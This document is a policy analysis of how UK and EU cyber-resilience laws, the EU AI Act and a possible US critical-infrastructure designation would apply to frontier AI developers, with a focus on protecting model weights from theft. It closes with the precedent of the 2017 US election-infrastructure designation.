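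The *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out two main penalty bands. Serious breaches could bring fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and lesser ones up to £10 million or 2%. For a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue, 4% would be about $520 million, or about 14 times the minimum fine for a year's violation under Senator Warner's July bill.

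The bill would let ministers use regulations to extend the rules to other activities that are essential to the economy or daily life. Ministers could also direct regulated organisations to act against a threat to national security, for example by isolating a high-risk system, according to ADS Group's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*. In August the government proposed a power to stop regulated organisations buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*).

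On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with regulations and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it far more broadly, as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make developers test their models and penalise those that refuse. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a broad power can have a modest stated purpose, and the amendment's reach will depend on the regulations.

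### The bill applied to three cases

The table shows whether each of the bill's categories covers Google DeepMind's research in London, an American developer that sells British customers access to models run on computers abroad, and a large British data centre that rents space to a frontier developer.

| Question | DeepMind's research | American developer | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it count as a data centre? | No, a research office does not | No | Yes |
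| Does it provide a covered digital service? | Not through research alone | Arguable | Only if it also sells cloud computing |
| Does it manage customers' IT? | No | Only if its agents do so | Usually not |
| Could a regulator designate it as a critical supplier? | No, research supplies no operator | Yes | No need, since it is already covered |
| Would the rules protect the weights? | Not before release | Possibly, for models on sale | Only from weaknesses in the site |

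**Google DeepMind.** The 2018 regulations already cover Google's cloud business. If Google sells a Gemini model through that business, the model's weights sit on systems that the regulated service relies on, so the security duty arguably extends to the weights. But if a spy used a London engineer's login to copy an experimental model from a separate research cluster, the bill would not require Google to have prevented the theft or to report it.

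The National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to obtain trade secrets for a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. This gives the police grounds to investigate a theft, but it sets no rules for how DeepMind guards its model weights, and a spy who works from abroad may never face a court.

The first uncertainty for the American developer is whether selling model access counts as cloud computing, which broadly means remote access to a shared pool of computing resources that expands with demand. The developer could argue that its customers buy answers rather than access to computing resources. A regulator could reply that software delivered over the internet often counts, and that every answer uses shared computers. Two peers, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the covered digital services to find out whether the definition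 already included generative models. If the definition does include them, the developer must appoint a British representative and meet the duties even if it has no office in the UK.

A minister told the Lords that managed service providers need regulation because they have deep access to customers' systems, according to Westminster Brief, which republishes parliamentary debates. A coding agent that maintains a company's network has much the same access. Its developer would probably be covered if it ran the agent for the customer under a continuing contract, but not if it only sold the software.

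The remaining route is designation as a critical supplier. Suppose several hospital trusts buy access to Claude directly from Anthropic to sort urgent referrals. The health regulator would have to establish four things:

1. Anthropic supplies an operator of an essential service directly.
2. Anthropic relies on network and information systems to do so.
3. An incident on those systems could disrupt patient care.
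4. The disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or daily life in some part of the UK.

The first two conditions are easily met. The third depends on whether staff can sort the referrals by hand. The fourth would probably not be met for one small trust, but might be for forty. If the trusts instead bought a scheduling product that a software company had built on Claude, Anthropic would not be their direct supplier. The regulator could designate the software company but would need another way to reach Anthropic. Smith warns that a developer could come under the bill because an energy company or data centre uses its model. That is possible, but the bill would not cover a developer on the basis of use alone.

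Even then, designation might protect the weights of the model that hospitals use but not those of a stronger unreleased one.

If each AI chip, with its share of the server, draws 1.5 kilowatts, a 50-megawatt site could hold about 33,000 chips. Even the 10-megawatt threshold for a company's own data centre corresponds to fewer than 7,000. Any British site large enough to train a frontier model would easily qualify.

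The operator's duties cover the systems it uses to run the site, such as power, cooling and door controls. If an intruder hacked the door controls and left with a drive containing model weights, the operator would probably have to report it. It might have to report the hack even if the intruder was stopped at the door, because the bill's definition of a data centre incident includes one that "could have had" a significant impact. CIRCIA excludes such near misses. But if the intruder used a stolen login to the tenant's software, the operator would have nothing to report, because its own systems would have worked properly.

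Electrical load is also a poor guide to where secrets such as model weights are stored. Two terabytes of weights fit on a single drive, so a site below 1 megawatt could hold a complete copy. Kidron proposed letting Ofcom include smaller data centres, but her test was also the likely impact on the economy and daily life, and a site that only stored a copy of the weights would fail it.

### The protective agencies and the AI Security Institute

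The National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, advises organisations on physical and personnel security. Its guidance covers how to lay out a site, choose tested locks and barriers, check job applicants and notice when an employee may be working for someone else. Most of this guidance is public, but more tailored advice goes mainly to critical national infrastructure and other organisations that hostile states are likely to target.

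The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, deals with computer systems. Any British organisation can use its public guidance and sign up for free alerts about suspicious activity on its network. The NCSC also helps with nationally significant incidents, whether or not the victim is on the infrastructure list. Much of its current concern is with attackers' use of AI. Its *Cyber chief*, published in November 2026, warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

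These agencies offer much of the help a frontier developer lacks, particularly in dealing with spies among its staff. Critical national infrastructure status could give DeepMind a stronger claim on their time, but DeepMind would still need a government body to sponsor its employees for national security vetting.

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 specialists who test what advanced models can do and how well their safeguards work, often before release. Unlike the two protective agencies, which help an organisation keep attackers out, the institute examines the danger a model could pose to everyone else. In October, the minister for AI told Parliament that the institute was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

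The institute is not a regulator and depends on cooperation for its access to models. Narayan described talks with the labs and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, which suggests that British officials did not take that access for granted. The institute's scientists could notice when a model had become valuable enough to steal and tell the protective agencies. A formal arrangement for this would be useful and would not require designating a new sector.

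### Proposals to bring AI developers in

Ministers have not proposed making AI developers a critical national infrastructure sector, and the closest proposals in Parliament concerned the bill. Besides the amendment on AI products, Kidron wanted the Information Commission or the AI Security Institute to be able to bring a small digital service provider under the rules if its risks were out of proportion to its size. This would let them cover a small lab that sold a powerful model, but not one that sold nothing. PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, also told the Commons in evidence that AI systems should be covered, citing the risks of autonomous systems in high-stakes settings.

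The government at first resisted widening the bill. In February, Baroness Lloyd, for the government in the Lords, replied in writing that data protection, competition, equality and online safety law already applied to AI. None of those laws was written to stop a foreign state from copying a model. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting)* records a minister's more general test for inclusion in the regime. The threat to daily life should be immediate, as with electricity, water and hospitals, and there should be little or no alternative supply. A developer whose customers can switch to a rival within days fails that test, even if the theft of its model weights would seriously harm the country.

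By autumn ministers were more willing to act. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. In October Narayan said the government was considering how to get near misses reported and reduce AI risks that spread across organisations. The amendment on AI followed a week later.

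Smith objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and so should avoid deterring their developers. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Such delays are harmful because British defenders also need the best models to find flaws in their software. But it is unclear from the figures how many of the delays came from security rules, and a duty to guard model weights need not delay a release. Smith's complaint about process is stronger, because the government tabled a far-reaching clause when Parliament had little time left to examine it.

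It is also unclear which department would lead an AI sector. Narayan's statement came from the Cabinet Office, a task force under Lord Vallance reports on AI directly to the Prime Minister, and DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) is now named after the culture and digital department.

Ministers could first make frontier AI a subsector of data infrastructure, name one lead department, and limit the subsector to developers that hold unreleased weights in Britain. DeepMind would then have a clear claim to help from both protective agencies. A duty to protect those weights would require regulations, made under the new AI clause if its final wording allows, or under a further act.

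## How far EU infrastructure and AI rules reach

The EU lists its critical sectors in legislation, whereas British ministers can add one by announcing it. Neither of the EU's two infrastructure directives mentions AI developers, so they apply to a company like Anthropic only if it fits a category written for other businesses, such as cloud computing. Since August 2025, the EU's separate AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to protect those models from attackers.

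### The sectors in NIS2

The EU's NIS2 Directive (*Directive 2022/2555*) sets cybersecurity rules for 18 sectors. Annex I lists 11 sectors "of high criticality", such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. Annex II lists seven others, including food, chemicals and research. The entries that could cover an AI developer are cloud computing and managed IT services in Annex I, and research organisations in Annex II.

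NIS2 normally covers a company in one of these categories if it has at least 50 staff, or if its yearly turnover and its balance sheet both exceed €10 million. Governments can also include a smaller company, for example because of its "specific importance" to its sector. A lab with 200 researchers and no sales would meet this size threshold, but the proposed CIRCIA rule in the US could exempt it as a small business.

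Large companies in Annex I sectors, generally those with at least 250 staff, are "essential entities". Most others are "important entities". Both have the same basic duties, but authorities can inspect essential entities at any time and usually act against important ones only after evidence of a breach. Each country's maximum fine must be at least the higher of €10 million and 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities, and the higher of €7 million and 1.4% for important ones. For a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue, 2% would be about $260 million.

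Companies must take security measures that suit their risks and take account of the state of the art. These must include backups, supplier checks, access control, staff security and, where appropriate, encryption. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be personally liable. If an essential entity ignores an order, the authority can ask for its chief executive to be temporarily suspended.

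The duty covers all the systems a company uses "for their operations or for the provision of their services", including a research cluster that holds an unreleased model. The British bill would protect only systems that a regulated service relies on.

### Whether selling model access is cloud computing

NIS2 defines cloud computing much as the British rules do, and its preamble explains each part of the definition (*The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*).

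| Part of the definition | Meaning | Does model access fit? |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand administration | Customers can obtain computing capabilities, such as server time, without the provider's staff | Arguable, because customers sign up by themselves but choose a model, not a server |
| Broad remote access | Customers connect over a network from many kinds of device | Yes |
| Scalable and elastic pool | The provider adds or removes resources as demand changes | Yes |
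| Shareable resources | Customers share equipment, with separate processing for each | Yes |

OpenAI and Anthropic are probably cloud providers in the EU, though a court could disagree. The preamble counts software and applications as computing resources, and software sold as an online service as cloud computing, so the argument that developers sell answers rather than computing is weak. It is weaker still if the developer also stores customers' files, runs their code or lets them train their own version of a model.

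The question matters less for their largest rivals. Google, Amazon and Microsoft already sell conventional cloud services, and Meta and SpaceX own social networks, which Annex II covers.

### Which country is responsible

A cloud provider outside the EU that offers services there must appoint a representative in a member state, and that state's authorities then supervise the provider. A provider with offices in several member states answers to the one where it mainly makes its cybersecurity decisions. If it makes those decisions outside the EU, it answers to the member state where it carries out cybersecurity operations or, failing that, the one where it has the most staff.

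OpenAI and Anthropic serve European customers through Irish subsidiaries, so Ireland is a likely candidate to supervise both under NIS2. But NIS2 is a directive, which binds governments, and private companies have no duties under it until a member state passes its own law. Member states had until October 2024 to do so. The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026) reported in August that Ireland had still not complied. A developer under Irish supervision may therefore have no enforceable NIS2 duties until Ireland passes its law.

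Corporate structure adds another uncertainty. If a spy copies model weights from a parent company's servers in California, the Irish subsidiary could say that the breach happened at a supplier. NIS2 requires companies to manage their suppliers' risks, but that duty is weaker than one placed directly on the parent. A regulator could reply that the parent is the real provider of the service.

A developer that only trains models may count as a research organisation, though not as a cloud provider. The definition of a research organisation covers those whose main goal is applied research or experimental development for commercial use. A Berlin lab with 200 staff that plans to sell its first model next year would probably qualify as an important entity. It would have to secure its systems and report serious incidents even though it had no customers. A similar lab in California would have no such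 duties, because the rule on appointing a representative does not extend to research organisations.

Under NIS2, a data centre that a lab runs only for its own purposes does not count as a "data centre service". The Berlin lab would still have to protect the computers inside, because they are part of its operations.

### The directive that mostly skips digital infrastructure

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022), the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, deals with dangers such as floods, sabotage and terrorism. According to the European Parliament's summary, it covers 11 sectors, including digital infrastructure but not research. Governments had until July 2026 to identify the critical organisations in each sector. Those organisations must assess their risks, protect their sites and report serious disruptions, normally within 24 hours.

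Most of this does not apply to digital infrastructure. Article 8, reproduced in Springlex's *Critical entities in the banking, financial market infrastructure and digital infrastructure sectors*, exempts that sector from the chapters on resilience duties and enforcement. Lawmakers wanted to avoid duplicating NIS2, which already requires digital companies to protect the physical surroundings of their systems.

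For AI developers, the most important loss is the chapter's provision on background checks, which lets critical organisations such as power companies ask the authorities to check the identity and criminal record of people in sensitive roles. A developer in the digital infrastructure sector can't use this provision. Governments can restore it in national law, because Article 8 lets them adopt stricter rules.

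Any organisation that a government identifies as critical still becomes an essential entity under NIS2, whatever its size. But the government must first find that an incident would significantly disrupt an essential service, so a developer would not qualify merely because its weights could be stolen without causing an outage.

### The AI Act's duty to protect models

The AI Act applies according to the type of model a company provides, not the sector it belongs to. It covers providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning companies that place broadly capable models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The 100,000-chip cluster that needs 29 days to reach California's threshold would reach the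 EU's in about three days.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk.

Under *Article 55 obligations of providers of general purpose AI models*, these developers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act's preamble mentions model theft and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. These provisions are closer to what a frontier developer needs than anything in the infrastructure directives, but "adequate" is open to wide interpretation.

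Independent experts drafted a code of practice that adds some detail to the Act, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers do not have to sign the code, but until the EU adopts a formal standard, they can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

Each signatory must set a "security goal" that states which attackers its defences should stop. At a minimum, these include outside attackers who don't work for a state, and insiders. This minimum roughly matches RAND's SL3. The goal must also cover other attackers the developer expects, which for a leading model should include foreign intelligence services. The code calls for measures such as a register of every place where weights are stored, limits on copying, background checks and independent security reviews. It exempts models less capable than one whose weights are already public.

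Developers might set their goals too low, as American power companies did when they could choose which assets to protect, but the Commission can tell a developer that its goal is inadequate.

The code sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights
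- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

The five-day deadline for reporting a theft depends on the code more than on the Act. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death or serious damage to property, and does not list theft. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code, and xAI signed its safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it could argue that it does not have to report a theft that has not yet caused harm.

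**Enforcement** began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models and require security improvements. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue, 3% would be about $390 million. The Commission published detailed rules for this supervision in March, according to PPC Land's *EU parliament committee backs AI act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

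Unreleased models are the main gap. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* says that the Act regulates only models on the EU market and excludes those still in research and development. The code partly closes this gap, because signatories promise to protect a model throughout its life, including before release. A model that a developer never intends to release is harder to classify. One passage of the preamble exempts models used purely for internal processes, but says the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk. A developer's lawyers would point to the exclusion in the Act's articles, which carry more legal weight than the preamble.

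### Stolen weights under each law

In the theft from the earlier timeline, staff discover on Monday at 15:00 that someone used a stolen login to copy an unreleased model. In this example, the developer sells access to other models in the EU, has signed the code, and is under the jurisdiction of a country that has put NIS2 into national law. It plans to release the stolen model in the spring.

| Latest time | Law | What is due |
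|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 15:00 | NIS2 | An early warning to the national incident response team |
| Wednesday, 15:00 | NIS2 | The team's first reply, where possible, with advice if the developer wants it |
| Thursday, 15:00 | NIS2 | A fuller notice with the severity and any technical traces of the attack |
| Thursday, 15:00 | Data protection law (GDPR) | A notice, if the theft puts people's personal data at risk |
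| Saturday | AI Act, through the code | A first report to the AI Office |
| One month after the fuller notice | NIS2 | A final report |
| Every four weeks until the case is resolved | AI Act, through the code | Updates, then a final report within 60 days |

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive adds no deadline.

NIS2 requires these reports only if the theft is "significant". Under a 2024 Commission regulation, an incident at a cloud provider is significant if it has caused, or could cause, the theft of the provider's trade secrets. Secret model weights are a clear example. The words "could cause" may also cover an intruder who reached the weights but failed to copy them, which CIRCIA would leave out. The Berlin research lab would have to rely on the directive's general test, under which an incident is significant if it could cause severe financial loss or considerable damage to others.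 The theft of a frontier model would probably meet that test.

Under NIS2, the first warning would arrive two days earlier than under CIRCIA. But if the developer falls under Irish jurisdiction, the requirements in the NIS2 rows may be unenforceable, and authorities might not receive the first mandatory report of the theft until Saturday.

The two reports also go to different bodies. The national response team can help remove an intruder, while the AI Office understands what the stolen model can do. NIS2 does not require the team to tell the AI Office, so the developer may have to explain the same theft twice while still investigating it. A rival that distilled the model through paid accounts would probably trigger none of these reports.

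### What the EU changed in 2026 and what it only proposed

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI omnibus | Adopted in June and in force since July | Gives the AI Office more power |
| NIS2 amendments | Proposed in January | Lighter supervision for some mid-sized companies |
| Revised Cybersecurity Act | Proposed in January | Possible bans on high-risk suppliers |
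| Single reporting point | Proposed in November 2025 | Possibly fewer duplicate reports |

**The AI omnibus** is the only one of these that is law. Parliament voted for it on 16 June, according to a Council of the EU record. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted it on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The omnibus is best known for postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems. More relevant to frontier developers, it gives the AI Office sole authority over AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, as the law firm MLGTS explains. The AI Office can therefore supervise both ChatGPT and the model behind it. The omnibus did not change the 10²⁵ threshold.

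The proposed NIS2 amendments would not add AI developers to the directive's scope. Freshfields' *EU cybersecurity package* lists digital identity wallets, business wallets and undersea data cables as the proposed additions to digital infrastructure. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) mentions AI mainly as a tool that state attackers use.

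Two of the changes could still affect developers. The first is a new class of "small mid-caps", which would normally count as important rather than essential entities. MoFo's *Easing the NIS2 Burden* gives the limits as fewer than 750 employees and either no more than €150 million in revenue or no more than €129 million on the balance sheet. An independent lab with 600 staff, €100 million in revenue and €5 billion worth of chips is an essential entity today if it sells model access, but it would move to the lighter category because its revenue is below the limit.

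The other change would stop national governments from adding their own technical requirements where the Commission has already set detailed ones, as it has for cloud providers. This would spare developers 27 versions of the same rule. It might also prevent a country from requiring, say, hardware limits on outgoing data before the Commission agreed to require them.

The accompanying revision of the Cybersecurity Act would let the EU exclude suppliers from countries it considers a security concern. This could reduce the risk of tampered equipment in data centres, but it could also be expensive. Xinhua's *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026) cites an estimate that Dutch businesses would lose €290 million to €2.2 billion in the first year, though a council that promotes trade with China sponsored the study.

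**The single reporting point** has lost much of its original purpose. The Commission proposed that companies send reports under several laws through one portal, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Conventus Law lists NIS2 and laws on data protection, finance, digital identity and critical entities among those the portal would cover. The AI Act is missing from the list, and in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the industry group DIGITALEUROPE asks the EU to include it. The portal would not change NIS2's deadlines, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

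France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden circulated a joint paper on the plan in March. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that several countries objected to a central system because they thought it would be complicated and a risk to national security. That worry is as reasonable here as it is for CIRCIA reports. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council backed national portals instead in October. Negotiations on a final text could not start until Parliament had agreed its own position.

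### Whether the EU already has what US campaigners want

In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft published an open letter urging company leaders to prioritise cyber defence. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence treated as a leadership priority* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the EU already required the reporting the four companies wanted. This is right about the legislation but overstates what works in practice while countries such as Ireland have no national law on such reporting.

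The EU has binding duties, backed by large fines, that a US designation would lack. Senator Warner's September bill would create comparable powers in the United States.

The EU is weaker at providing security help. NIS2 entitles covered companies to ask national response teams for vulnerability scans, near real-time monitoring and support during an incident. These services resemble CISA's and have the same limits. The directive leaves national security to member states, so the EU has no intelligence agency of its own that could warn a lab about a particular spy or vet its staff. The AI Office supervises developers and can fine them, so it is an awkward source of confidential security advice.

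The EU has no single lead agency for AI security. A breach at one developer could involve the AI Office, a cybersecurity authority and a data protection authority, possibly in different countries. The EU also offers no liability shield. NIS2 provides only that reporting an incident must not itself increase a company's liability.

A US designation could tie security duties to particular models, as the AI Act does, but should explicitly cover models that developers keep for internal use. The EU could fix its main gap by adding providers of models with systemic risk to Annex I of NIS2 while the amendments to that directive are still open. This would settle the argument about cloud computing and give those developers a clear claim to help from the response teams. The same amendment should let them request background checks on everyone who can copy the weights.

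## Judging whether designation protects, entrenches or only signals

The EU gave frontier developers binding security duties without calling them critical infrastructure. A US designation would apply the label without imposing such duties, and people disagree about what the label alone would change. Supporters expect real protection. Critics expect an empty gesture, an advantage for the biggest companies, or a pretext for monitoring people who oppose AI. More than one of these predictions could be right. The best precedent for testing them is the US election system, which was designated in 2017.

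### The case for real protection

Americans for Responsible Innovation says that a lab's own protection "stops at the firm's perimeter", and the government help it needs beyond that is scarce. According to CyberScoop, agencies give real weight to critical infrastructure status when they decide where that help goes. If a lab is one of five victims calling CISA when only two response teams are free, the status gives an official a reason to send one to the lab.

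Supporters also want someone in charge before a crisis. At the April 2026 House hearing, Andy Ogles complained that nobody could say which agency should lead the response to an attack on a data centre, ClearanceJobs reported. Aviation and banking software had outages in November, and even Boguslaw, who opposes designation, mentions reports that hasty patches for flaws found by AI had caused them. A lead agency with standing contacts might have helped companies decide which patches to test first. But Gold Eagle, the government's new vulnerability clearinghouse, already has much of that job.

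Designation can also be a basis for later law and diplomacy. The Congressional Research Service (2019) noted that election systems, once designated, came under a non-binding 2015 UN report, under which countries should not damage infrastructure that serves the public. The Treasury can also impose sanctions on foreigners who attack critical infrastructure. AI developers would gain less from either. Copying a model's weights does not damage a service, so the UN wording would not cover it, and the Treasury can already punish major cyber theft of trade secrets.

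Developers can already get most of the free services, so the supporters' case for designation depends on priority and a standing channel. Both are worth having but need staff.

### The case that it is only a label

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told ClearanceJobs that Washington keeps "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it". If CISA shrinks while data centres become more important, he said, "policymakers trade substance for ceremony". Doc McConnell of Finite State, another security company, wanted any designation to come with clear outcomes and committed resources. Both men work for companies that could sell such protection, and they were discussing data centres, not AI developers.

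Proposed cuts to CISA support their worry. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that the President's budget proposal for the next year would cut up to $707 million and 766 full-time posts from the agency.

An older critique is that the label means little because it already covers almost everything. The Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, written in early 2024, notes that CISA's profile of the chemical sector includes cosmetics, bookbinding and vehicle paint, and that the commercial facilities sector includes 2.1 million office buildings and the film industry. By CISA's figures, chemicals, commercial facilities and healthcare make up 25%, 20% and 17.4% of the economy. These shares may overlap, but they leave out the 13 other sectors. If most of the economy has priority, being on the list is little guide to who gets help first.

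The Mercatus Center mainly criticized regulation of AI used inside critical infrastructure. It accepted that a broad category makes sense for sharing threat information, the system's original purpose, but thought Congress was wrong to attach rules to that category. For example, a seemingly narrow 2023 Senate bill on AI that directly operates critical infrastructure would probably have covered a driverless taxi, because ride-sharing belongs to the transportation sector.

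The objections that critical infrastructure status is meaningless and that it is dangerous are compatible, because a label that gives officials no guidance can still bring a company under any later law that refers to it. The Mercatus Center preferred a short list of systemically important infrastructure. A subsector of about six frontier developers would avoid most of the problem of overly broad designation, but it would not shrink the other sectors that also need CISA's attention.

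### The case that it entrenches the leaders

Security has large fixed costs. A $50 million-a-year programme of guards, isolated networks and mock thefts would take about 0.4% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $100 million. Fewer investors might fund new labs if they expected each one to need such a programme.

Incumbents could also shape the rules. Councils under ANCHOR-CI, the new partnership system, can meet in private, and a few developers would probably hold most of the seats on an AI council. They might sincerely recommend the security methods they already use. The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board drew a similar complaint in 2024. Its members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, and ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* covered objections that developers of open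 models were missing. The board met for less than a year, which was too short to show whether its advice favoured its members.

Lenders may also offer a designated developer lower interest rates if they think the government will not let it fail. A rate half a percentage point lower on $20 billion of debt would save the company $100 million a year, twice the cost of the security programme above. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a lead agency that would coordinate financing and emergency powers over production. The stated purpose is to secure supply chains and speed up construction, but a struggling lab would surely cite the same powers to seek a bailout.

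The government's record of rescuing failing firms in designated sectors is mixed. Banking and finance was already a critical infrastructure sector in September 2008, when the government let Lehman Brothers fail and rescued the insurer AIG a day later. Officials were judging how far each failure would spread. Designation does not settle that question, though an AI developer's lobbyists could cite it when arguing for a rescue.

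The evidence for entrenchment is thin, and much of the argument is about binding standards, since designation alone imposes almost no costs. Free security help could even favour small labs, which can't afford a large team of their own. The closed councils are a more immediate concern because they require no new law.

### The case that it widens surveillance

Boguslaw reports the most serious charge in a November article in the *American Prospect*. Unnamed sources told the magazine that the status would "serve largely to step up surveillance activities on individual critics" of AI models. Readers cannot tell who these people are or how they would know.

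The public document that the article discusses gives this claim little support. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed sharing intelligence about risks to the AI sector, and its recommendations don't ask for information about critics. But the wording would still let an official decide that protests are such a risk.

Monitoring that already happens is better documented. In an earlier article, Boguslaw quotes an Anthropic job advertisement that lists "activism" alongside terrorism and crime among the threats an intelligence specialist would track. In a podcast interview, an Anthropic security manager described getting an hour's warning that a protest had moved forward, which let the company take an executive into a hotel by a service entrance. The article's link to critical infrastructure is Boguslaw's own inference. Boguslaw (2026) also obtained threat reports that private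 intelligence firms were selling about opponents of data centres. One firm, RANE Network, had sent a product offering to the federal energy regulator.

Public authorities are also watching AI's critics. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a police document that shows officers scanning social media for posts against AI data centres. In September the Justice Department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals in public activity, including demonstrations, must notify the government. The warning named no protests, but Klippenstein (2026) concluded in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* that it was aimed at AI's critics, partly because President Trump had just blamed China for opposition to AI. IBTimes UK's *Secret Docs Reveal Trump Admin Zeroes in on Data Centers* gives a second-hand account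 of federal documents that treat such critics as potential extremists.

All this happened without a designation, so surveillance does not require one, but a designation could make it easier. A developer's complaint about protesters would reach officials as a report about critical infrastructure, perhaps in a closed meeting. The 2015 information-sharing law covers only cyber threats, so it would not protect such an exchange, but it would not stop a company from talking to the police either.

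Companies need to report real threats. Anthropic told San Francisco police about a man who had told Claude he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights". The man later told a newspaper he was joking, and Anthropic declined to show the police his messages. A designation could allow reports of specific threats of violence or sabotage, prohibit exchanging information about lawful speech and protest, and require an inspector general to check the records each year.

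### What happened to election systems

On 6 January 2017, two weeks before leaving office, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson made election infrastructure a subsector of government facilities. The subsector included voter registration databases, voting machines and polling places. Intelligence agencies published their findings on Russian interference in the 2016 election the same day. In *Statement by Secretary Jeh Johnson on the Designation of Election Infrastructure* (2017), Johnson promised to prioritize help for elections "on a more formal and enduring basis". He acknowledged that many state and local officials were opposed, and said the decision did not mean a federal takeover or regulation.

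Opponents disliked how Johnson had made the decision as well as the decision itself. McCormick (2017), a member of the federal Election Assistance Commission, described a call the day before the announcement that was supposed to explain Johnson's current thinking to the states. The next day's press release repeated a sentence from Johnson's remarks on the call word for word, so McCormick concluded that the consultation was not genuine. In February the states' chief election officials passed a bipartisan resolution against the designation, according to NASS's *States Form Election Cybersecurity Task Force* (2017). Indiana's Connie Lawson told the Senate in June that teaching the department how elections work was draining limited resources. Lawson (2017) called for the designation's repeal.

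Opposition softened as states began to receive federal help. Election officials and federal agencies formed a coordinating council, and CISA funded an information-sharing centre for election offices, the EI-ISAC. GAO's *Election Security* (2020) found that by November 2019 the centre's members included all 50 states and 2,267 local election offices, up from 1,384 local offices the year before. In 2018 and 2019, 40 states and 161 local offices used CISA's continuous vulnerability scanning, and 47 states took part in an exercise in June 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *The Election Infrastructure Subsector* describes a case in which states reported possible malicious activity and the Department of Homeland Security passed the details on.

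GAO interviewed officials from eight states, and those from seven were very satisfied with CISA's election work. Officials from five said the relationship had improved markedly since 2017. But CISA had not finished its plans for the 2020 election. Earlier reviews had found that classified briefings came with no version officials could show their technical staff, that field staff could deliver few services quickly on election day, and that it was unclear what CISA would do in a major incident.

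The centre had reached only about 22% of the country's roughly 10,300 local election jurisdictions, and the scanning service less than 2%. GAO warned that its interviews did not represent all states. More importantly, GAO measured services and satisfaction but did not assess whether elections had become harder to attack.

The designation also cannot be credited with all of the improvement. Johnson later testified that 33 states had used the department's scanning or advice before the 2016 election, when elections had not yet been designated. In 2018 Congress also gave states $380 million for election security. The Russian attack probably made many officials more willing to accept help.

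### The cuts of 2025

In March 2025 CISA ended its funding for the EI-ISAC, writing in a letter quoted by Governing that the work "no longer supports Department priorities". In an exchange published by Spotlight PA (2025), CISA told critics that the nonprofit that ran the centre could have found other funding, and that election offices could still get the same support as other critical infrastructure. That November the agency also dropped the election-day situation room where officials had shared news of bomb threats and cyberattacks (Bloomberg Government, *US Elections Face Security Test as DHS Cuts Local Support*, 2025).

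The centre stayed open by charging its members. By June 2026 it had less than 20% of its former membership, according to *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (Parks, 2026). Paul Lux, a Republican election supervisor in Florida who used to chair the centre, described "radio silence" from CISA. CISA said it still offered free services on request, but did not say how many offices had received any.

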